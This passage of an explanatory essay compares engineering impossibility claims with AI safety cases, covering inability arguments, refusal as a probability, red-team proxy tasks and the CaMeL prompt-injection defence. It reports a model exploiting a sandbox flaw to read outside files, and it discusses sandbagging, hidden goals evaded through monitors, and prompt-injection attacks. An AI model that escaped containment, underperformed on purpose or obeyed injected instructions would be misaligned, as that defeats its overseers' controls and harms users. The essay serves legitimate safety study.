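1. The requirements are wrong. The program does what its designers asked for, and they asked for the wrong thing.
2. The formal version of the requirements, the design or the assumptions contains a contradiction. Anything at all follows from a contradiction, so the proof is worthless.
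3. The formal version is consistent but does not mean what its author intended.
4. The proof leaves something out, such as the last step from the proved design to the code that actually runs. A proof may assume exact square roots, for instance, and a real computer rounds them.
5. The program that checks the proof has a fault and accepts a false theorem.

Rushby considers wrong requirements the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, but assigns them to the safety case as a whole, since they would undermine any program, proved or not. Contradictory assumptions can be ruled out by exhibiting something that satisfies all the assumptions at once. Three hazards remain for someone who has to state a probability of perfection. From personal experience, Rushby ranks a formal statement with the wrong meaning first, gaps in the proof second, and a faulty checker a distant third. Rushby knew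 of no false theorem from one of the major verification systems that had made it into use, although people outside the field tend to worry most about the checker.

Engineers can address the leading hazard by challenging a formal statement before relying on it. If the statement is right, some things should follow from it and others should not, and engineers can try to prove both. Researchers who ran computer checks on a number of specifications written without such checks found flaws in most of them. To catch gaps, Rushby recommends testing the finished program however good its proof is, because tests also probe the assumptions the proof depends on.

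The bugs in the three distributed systems do not follow this ranking. Gaps accounted for 11, wrong statements for 3 and checking tools for 2. Sixteen bugs in three research prototypes are too few to settle the ranking, and a count does not measure how likely each bug is to cause a failure. Research prototypes may also have rougher connecting code than a reactor's protection system. Still, an assessor who spent nearly all their effort on the meaning of the formal statements would have missed most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found.

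Rushby also suggests numbers. For a simple, proved backup to a more complex system, an assessor might aim for a probability of imperfection of about 1 in 10,000. Rushby thinks that careful work could justify 1 in 10,000 for wrong statements, a similar figure for gaps, and 1 in 100,000 for the checker. Added together these make

0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00021

or about 1 in 4,800, roughly twice the target. The difference is small beside the uncertainty in each figure. None of the three is an observed frequency, and on the evidence of the distributed systems 1 in 10,000 for gaps looks optimistic unless someone has tested the boundary thoroughly. Almost none of the doubt concerns the proof itself, however, and the same was true of the subtraction in the argument about the tanks.

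### Where the claims broke

The table sets out what each claim relied on and what became of it.

| Claim | What it relied on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EBR-II shuts itself down if cooling fails | Metal fuel, pumps that slow gradually, no rod withdrawn | The conditions held, and so did the claim |
| Flamanville's vessel and steam lines will not break | Steel and welds of the promised quality | Some fell short, but nothing broke |
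| The Therac-25 cannot overdose a patient | Software without dangerous errors | The software had at least two |
| The Ariane value stays below 32,767 | A flight path like Ariane 4's | A new rocket flew a different path |
| CompCert's proved stages preserve meaning | A complete description of the processor | Tests found one gap, which the assembler covered |
| The three distributed systems behave as proved | Correct connecting code, specifications and tools | 16 bugs in these |

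The claims that failed did so because a condition they depended on was not met. The laws of nature and arithmetic held in every case. Hot metal expanded, a 16-bit number stored only values within its range, and no one found a false step in the proofs.

This is less of a discovery than it seems, because on Lange's account no constraint could have broken here, whatever had happened. The six cases are also a poor sample, since three are famous because something went wrong and one because it succeeded in front of an invited audience. An engineer cannot use them to estimate how often claims of impossibility fail.

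These cases are more useful for showing who knew about the condition. At EBR-II the team had written the conditions down and measured them. Before starting the reactor for each loss-of-flow test, they timed how long the pumps took to stop, and during start-up they checked that the feedback was as strong as they had assumed. Ariane's engineers had thought about the physical limit but left no record of it in the program where their successors would see it. At Flamanville the condition was written down but did not reach all of the welders. The bugs in the distributed systems came largely from assumptions about disks and networks that were so ordinary that nobody had tested them.

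EBR-II's success needs the same scrutiny. The tests lasted minutes, under special procedures, with a trained team watching each condition. They could not show whether the operators of a commercial reactor would keep its pumps heavy, its fuel metallic and its control rods in place, as they would have to for decades, through changes of owner and supplier.

The Therac-25 differs from the other cases because it never had a constraint that could be lost. Nothing about the machine's shape, the laws of nature or arithmetic prevented the strong beam from reaching a patient without the target in place. AECL only expected that its software would not let this happen, but called it impossible.

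## How do safety cases for AI systems argue from what a system cannot do?

AI developers can make the same mistake as the maker of the Therac-25. "The system cannot do that" may mean that the system isn't connected to the equipment it would need, that it lacks the skill, or that its developers trained it to refuse. Each of these can stop being true in a different way, so a safety case has to specify which one it relies on.

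Most recent work concerns large language models (the programs behind chatbots) and agents, which are language models that can also use tools such as a web browser. A language model learns from a huge amount of text, and its developers discover much of what it can do by testing it afterwards. They have no drawing that lists its abilities the way the drawings of the two tanks list the tanks' volumes.

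### Limits outside the model and inside it

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims, arguments and evidence found in safety cases for AI. They use the term "capability-limited" for claims that a system is safe because of something it cannot do. The limit is control-based if somebody imposed it from outside, and intrinsic if it comes from the model itself.

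Control-based limits can prevent a system from sending commands to industrial machinery, connecting to the internet, using unapproved tools, or handling anything except text. A model with intrinsic limits might, for example, know nothing outside an approved field or be unable to start a task without a human instruction.

Control-based limits most resemble the two tanks. Lee and colleagues give the example that an AI system with no external network access cannot send out sensitive data. No wording can change that, just as no pump can deliver a ninth cubic metre from a tank that holds eight. But the argument also needs the condition that no person passes the data on, because someone could copy it from the screen and email it.

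A limit that software enforces also depends on the software having no flaws that the system can exploit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a language model released in September, describes an incident during outside testing. The model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

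A limit on what a system can do may hold and still not rule out the harm. For example, a model that produces only text can still write a program that draws a picture.

Lee and colleagues also describe causal or explanatory arguments, which attribute safety to a mechanism engineers understand. One kind relies on features that make a system dependable, such as handing control to a human after a fault. Another starts from a past failure. In their example, an AI-based risk management system kept crashing after long use. Engineers suspected a memory leak, corrupted data or overheating, and tests indicated a leak. They repaired the part that manages memory, and the crashes stopped.

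That argument compares how the system ran with and without the repair, and the example of the two tanks has no such comparison. The argument can't be made about a catastrophe that has never happened, which is what many AI safety cases are about.

### Is a trained refusal a constraint?

Lee and colleagues count trained refusal as an intrinsic limit, but count refusal by a separate filter as control-based. In their summary table, they class the argument from refusal as deductive and describe refusal as a built-in property that "inherently" prevents unsafe actions. That would put refusal in the same class as the spare room in the receiver.

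Refusal does not belong among the constraints that hold by design. An engineer can check the conditions of such a constraint, such as the size of the receiver, without waiting to see whether the harm occurs. If the condition for refusal is that the model turns down every harmful request, it only restates the outcome. If the condition is that the developers trained the model to refuse, an assessor can check it, but it does not imply the outcome, because models with such training sometimes comply.

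Anthropic's testers recognize that refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Refusals would have lowered Mythos 5.1's scores in several tests of how much it could help with biological weapons, so the testers took those scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safeguards. The finished model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better when the standing instructions on Anthropic's website included safety guidance, which it would not need if it were unable to help.

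*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses "inability" only for systems that could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, and "trustworthiness" for systems that could but reliably behave as intended. Testing may overstate a system's trustworthiness, because users may try harder than the testers did to find a request that elicits harmful behavior, and a rare input may cause a failure that the tests missed.

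A tendency can still deserve credit, but as a probability of failure on demand. Suppose a model refuses 999 out of 1,000 harmful requests, and that each attempt is independent. A user who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, since

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The independence assumption probably makes the model look better than it is, because users learn from their failures. An engineer who had treated refusal as a constraint would have put zero here.

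Lee and colleagues are more careful in their longer discussion than in the table. They expect evidence from adversarial testing, and in their example argument they say that training enforces refusal only "across tested scenarios". But in the same example they also claim that the system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, which no number of refusals could support.

### Arguing from weakness

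An inability argument in the strict sense makes no appeal to good behaviour. It says that the system is too weak to cause the harm even if someone removes every safeguard. Clymer and colleagues set out the standard version, in which a red team, a group that plays the part of an attacker, does much of the work:

1. The red team identifies ways in which users or the AI system could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
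2. It designs proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that anyone able to carry out those plans should also be able to do.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at those tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will still fail the tasks throughout the period of use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
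6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful plans as real users or the system itself.

If causing a harm requires an ability that the system lacks, the system cannot cause that harm. Almost none of the doubt concerns this logic, as with the subtraction in the two-tank argument. Clymer and colleagues expect the last step to be hard to justify, because a red team will not think of everything. For example, users may combine the model with other software in a way that makes it much more capable.

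*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of argument to cyberattacks. In one branch, the developer claims that someone without technical training, even with the model's help, cannot find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. The developer tests this with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of characters. The developer also has to establish how well people at each level do without the model, to know which score should cause concern.

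The template starts with the easiest harmful plans. If the model cannot help with those, it is unlikely to help with harder ones. This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that what is harder for people is also harder for models. A model might fail a task that a beginner finds easy and still be useful for something that only experts attempt.

Goemans and colleagues record the ways each step could fail, which they call defeaters. Evaluators may have commercial reasons to choose tasks the model does badly. A foreign government may have secret data that would let it train the model better than the evaluators could. The model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, though Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024. Their main remedy for hidden ability is to set the pass mark low enough that a model could be somewhat stronger than it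 looked without being dangerous.

The two branches of the template's argument are certain to cover all cases, because every cyberattack is either of a conventional type or not. But this gives no information about the model, and nobody knows how to test the branch for novel attacks. For that branch, the developer has to watch for new attacks after release, revise the safety case and, in an emergency, withdraw the model, which is impossible if the developer has let people download it.

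The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities in future, which would show how small doubts about each step add up. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of Clymer and colleagues' six steps, and the doubts are independent, the whole argument holds with a probability of 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Without assuming independence, the assessor can conclude only that the probability is at least 70%. The remainder, 26% in the first case and up to 30% in the second, is the chance that the argument gives no protection. The chance of a catastrophe may be lower, because a dangerous model may never meet a dangerous user.

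An inability of this kind is also temporary. A plant whose pumps all happen to be too weak to push liquid over a wall loses that protection when someone installs a stronger pump, and AI developers are deliberately trying to build more capable models. Clymer and colleagues therefore expected developers to move from arguments based on inability to arguments based on control (restrictions around the system), then trustworthiness, and eventually the judgment of other AI systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that once models cross dangerous thresholds, developers will have to argue that nobody will use the models' abilities to cause unacceptable harm.

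### Which inability arguments were left in 2026?

Anthropic's published assessments show how far this had progressed by 2026. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares the report's main arguments with those in the September system card.

| Harm | Claude Opus 4.6, February | Claude Mythos 5.1, September |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to make known chemical or biological weapons | Safeguards | Safeguards |
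| Helping to make new kinds | Inability | Inability, with some of the same safeguards added |
| Automating AI research | Inability, mainly from a staff survey | Inability, mainly from daily use |
| Hiding dangerous goals from testers | Inability, with evidence about training and behaviour | The same, with a stronger monitoring model |

Anthropic no longer argues that its best models are too weak to help with known weapons. It says it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the threshold, and treats the model as if it does. The safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones.

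For new kinds of weapon, the company still argues from what its models cannot do, but the claim has become narrower. In February it judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help groups that already had good resources. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 could not substitute for the few world-leading specialists such a group would need. A model can fall short of that and still help a good deal. Biology experts who worked with the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. None of them rated it equal to a world-leading specialist, and they found that it had few original ideas and made mistakes that only a knowledgeable user would catch.

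One exercise, by contrast, suggests that a language model can help make up for missing expertise. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using language models, planned a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were generalists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. With only five teams and a defensive task, the exercise cannot settle whether the model could replace a weapons specialist, but it tested that kind of substitution more directly than a written examination would.

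The argument that AI systems cannot automate AI research has lost most of its original evidence, because by February Opus 4.6 was passing most of the automated tests. In a test of speeding up a program, it achieved a 427-fold improvement, when a 300-fold improvement was considered equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic relied instead on a survey in which none of 16 staff members thought the model could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The company called the case for ruling out the danger "more tenuous than for any previous model".

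METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the February report with access to some unpublished material. It concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report does not adequately support its rating of the risk as "very low".

In September, Anthropic did not run the old tests, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. Its main evidence was that staff who used Mythos 5.1 every day did not find it close to replacing senior researchers. It also measured the pace of its research and found that AI had not produced a sustained doubling. In a newer test, models try to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's engineers have already solved. The company thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and counts the result as further evidence that Mythos 5.1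 could not. But Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below an earlier model that staff found somewhat less useful, so the test may not measure the limit of a model's ability very well.

When a model fails a capability test, the developer has evidence that it lacks the ability. Once the model passes, the developer can no longer use the test as evidence that it is not dangerous, though passing does not prove that it is. Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company wrote that it was less confident about an unreleased model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Axios also reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

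The argument about hidden goals shows especially clearly how these safety cases depend on a model's weakness. Anthropic cited ordinary blunders, such as miscalculating dates and accidentally deleting files, as evidence that Opus 4.6 could not keep dangerous goals secret through many tests. That is reasonable evidence for a model that makes such mistakes, but it weakens as models become more reliable. Mythos 5.1 did better than its predecessors on some tests of covert behaviour, and Anthropic partly offset this by using a stronger model as a monitor. Under Clymer and colleagues' definitions, an argument that needs the monitor is a control argument and no longer rests on inability alone.

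The claim about cyberattacks has also become weaker. In the 2024 template, the question was whether a model could raise an untrained person to the level of an apprentice. Anthropic now accepts that Mythos 5.1 can give meaningful technical help with attacks that use known methods, and argues only that it does not reach the next tier, in which a model runs whole operations by itself and develops new attack methods.

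### What replaced them

The measures that took over have to work each time. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with more safeguards. The limits on what the public can do with Fable are therefore control-based, in Lee and colleagues' terms. After a large increase in ability in April, Anthropic had restricted access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, instead of releasing it generally. Restricting access depends on choosing the right customers and preventing theft of the model, but not on a filter recognising dangerous questions.

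The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Even if no harm occurred in those eleven months, that would be little evidence of how much the classifiers matter, since perhaps none of the contractors wanted a weapon.

A model too weak to help someone cause harm cannot do so in any conversation, including unfiltered ones. While inability arguments were true, they were better in this respect than the arguments that replaced them.

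### Commands that cannot take effect

Some limits do not weaken as models improve. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a design for agents that deals with prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document in the hope that an agent will read and obey them. Training can make a model less likely to obey, but that is again a tendency. CaMeL separates the user's instructions from everything else the agent reads:

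1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. Another model reads the untrusted material and extracts information from it, but cannot use any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the data against a security policy.

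Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a delivery note and email the summary to the plant manager. The note contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to a stranger. The first model wrote the plan without seeing the note. The plan has no step that opens the customer list, and the hidden instruction cannot add one, however persuasive it is.

This is a constraint in the full sense, but a narrow one. The hidden line could still make the summary false, for instance by stating that the receiver is empty when it holds 3 cubic metres. And if the user asks the agent to reply to whatever address appears in the note, the author of the note chooses who gets the email. Only a security policy written to cover that case can then prevent a leak. The guarantee also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, that the interpreter has no faults, and that users who must approve exceptions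 do not approve everything.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) finds a further gap. CaMeL's plans use a restricted version of the Python programming language, and some of Python's features, such as taking a different path when an error occurs, make a program hard to analyse before it runs. The paper concludes that this prevents strong guarantees about where information flows, and points to languages that can check the flow in advance. It still rates CaMeL above an ordinary sandbox in one respect. CaMeL can check where an email's contents came from, whereas a sandbox that permits email will let through a plausible message containing secrets.

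CaMeL's protection reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks that includes attempts to hijack the agent, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. *AgentSys* (2026) reports a much larger reduction with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. The researchers were proposing a rival defence, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in CaMeL. The most likely explanation for the difference between the two results is that a weak model often writes a poor plan when it cannot look at the material first.

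A simpler defence in the same comparison, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, solved 63% of ordinary tasks, but about 15% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL's result of zero successful attacks differs in kind from a low score by a well-trained model, because CaMeL's design explains why injected commands fail. The tests therefore served to check that the software matched the design, and were not the only evidence that injected commands fail.

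### Proving that a system is safe

Researchers have also proposed extending this kind of assurance from injected commands to harm in general. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues used the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that would give AI systems "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", a phrase quoted by Goemans and colleagues. Each approach needs three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a probability instead of a certainty.

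For an AI system that controls the pump between the two tanks, the specification could limit the receiver to 10 cubic metres at all times. The world model would contain the tank volumes, the flow rate and the rule that liquid neither appears nor disappears. The verifier would have to prove that no sequence of commands the system can issue breaks the limit.

Feakins and colleagues doubt that mathematical proof can cope with large general-purpose networks, since engineers have long questioned its usefulness even for simpler software. Guaranteed safe AI can avoid part of this problem by checking each proposed action before it is carried out, as CaMeL's interpreter checks each tool call, so that the verifier does not have to analyse the network itself. Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple led at ARIA, a British government research agency, set out to build "gatekeepers" of this kind for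 particular uses.

The more serious objection is that the specification and the world model may be wrong, as with proved software. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof applies to a description of the world, and that no one can prove the description right. If the liquid froths and the world model omits frothing, the floor gets wet despite a valid proof. If the pipe leaks, the floor gets wet even though the system has met its specification. An engineer can list most such omissions for a pump, but for a system that talks to millions of people, nobody knows how to write down which effects are harmful, let alone predict them all.

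The size of the problem is easy to see in numbers. Let p be the chance of harm that the verifier has proved, m the chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, and s the chance that the specification is. Then

P(harm) ≤ p + m + s

If p is one in a million, m is 2% and s is 1%, the bound is about 3%. A better proof would lower only p, which is already negligible.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues addressed the world model in a 2024 paper on whether a "Bayesian oracle" could prevent harm from an agent. Their method keeps many theories of the world and weighs each by how well it fits the data. It blocks an action if any still-plausible theory predicts that the action would break the safety specification. This is more cautious than trusting one model, and uncertainty about the world can count against an action. But the true theory, or one close to it, must be among those considered,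 and the method takes the specification as given. It would stop the pump only if one of its theories allowed for frothing.

Guaranteed safe AI therefore seems most promising in settings such as a chemical plant or an electricity grid, where people already have good models and agree on what counts as harm. An AI controller there would have something like the status of the spare room. For general-purpose AI, the approach is still a research programme, and no developer could yet base a safety case on it.

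### Clean tests or careful design

Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that the safety cases developed from Clymer and colleagues' work present a system as safe because its developer cannot find anything wrong with it at release. In aerospace, by contrast, an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Manufacturers do test engines, for instance against bird strikes, but testing is one step among many.

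The complaint fits the inability arguments well. Five of Clymer and colleagues' six steps concern what a red team looked for, what the system failed to do, and how good the search was. None mentions a decision that made the system weak. Clymer and colleagues say that they focus on deployment decisions and that others could adapt the framework to training decisions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* also gives the complaint some support, since at most 10% of the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed linked their claims to monitoring and follow-up after release.

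Feakins and colleagues also find a gap in the cyberattack template, which links the claim that a model poses no risk of novel attacks directly to evidence, with no argument in between. The evidence consists of plans for monitoring, revision and emergency withdrawal. Those plans may show that the developer would respond to a new kind of attack, but they don't show that none will occur.

The alternative from Feakins and colleagues starts with the hazard and covers the whole life of the system. For chemical and biological weapons, a developer would first try to keep dangerous material out of the model's training text, though Feakins and colleagues accept that some will remain because there is too much text. The developer would then train the model to refuse, add safeguards for what refusal misses, and record who accepts the remaining risk. Kletz's approach to chemicals follows the same order.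 This order also treats refusal as a way to reduce a hazard that could not be removed, which is a more suitable place for it than the one in Lee and colleagues' table.

Design decisions count for a lot in aerospace safety cases because engineers know how a thicker spar affects a wing. Lee and colleagues point out that developers do not build a language model's abilities line by line, and that new ones can appear with size, further training or new tools. A developer who removes dangerous texts from the training data cannot calculate what the model will infer from the rest, and has to test it. Until the effects of training are as predictable as those of a thicker spar, an AI safety case based mainly on design decisions would rest on weaker knowledge than its aerospace counterpart, even if it followed the same form well.

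Some developers already argue partly from design. In its February report, Anthropic claims that its training methods are unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals. One reason is that it does not train models on very long or real-world tasks, which might reward them for gaining power. To check this, it had an earlier model rate each training exercise from 0 to 100 for how much it might encourage power-seeking, and no exercise that the model managed to rate scored above 18. Feakins and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence, which concerns something the developer chose to leave out. But Anthropic admits that it has no precise definition of a suitably narrow exercise, and the ratings came from a language model. The company also relies on good experience with similar earlier models, and says that this reasoning cannot show in advance that all its future models will be safe.

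Others doubt that safety cases are the right tool at all. Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's worry resembles safety engineers' long-standing worry about "paper safety", where the document is used only to approve a decision already made. This risk is greater for inability arguments than for most others, because the company that chooses the proxy tasks and the pass mark usually wants to release the model.
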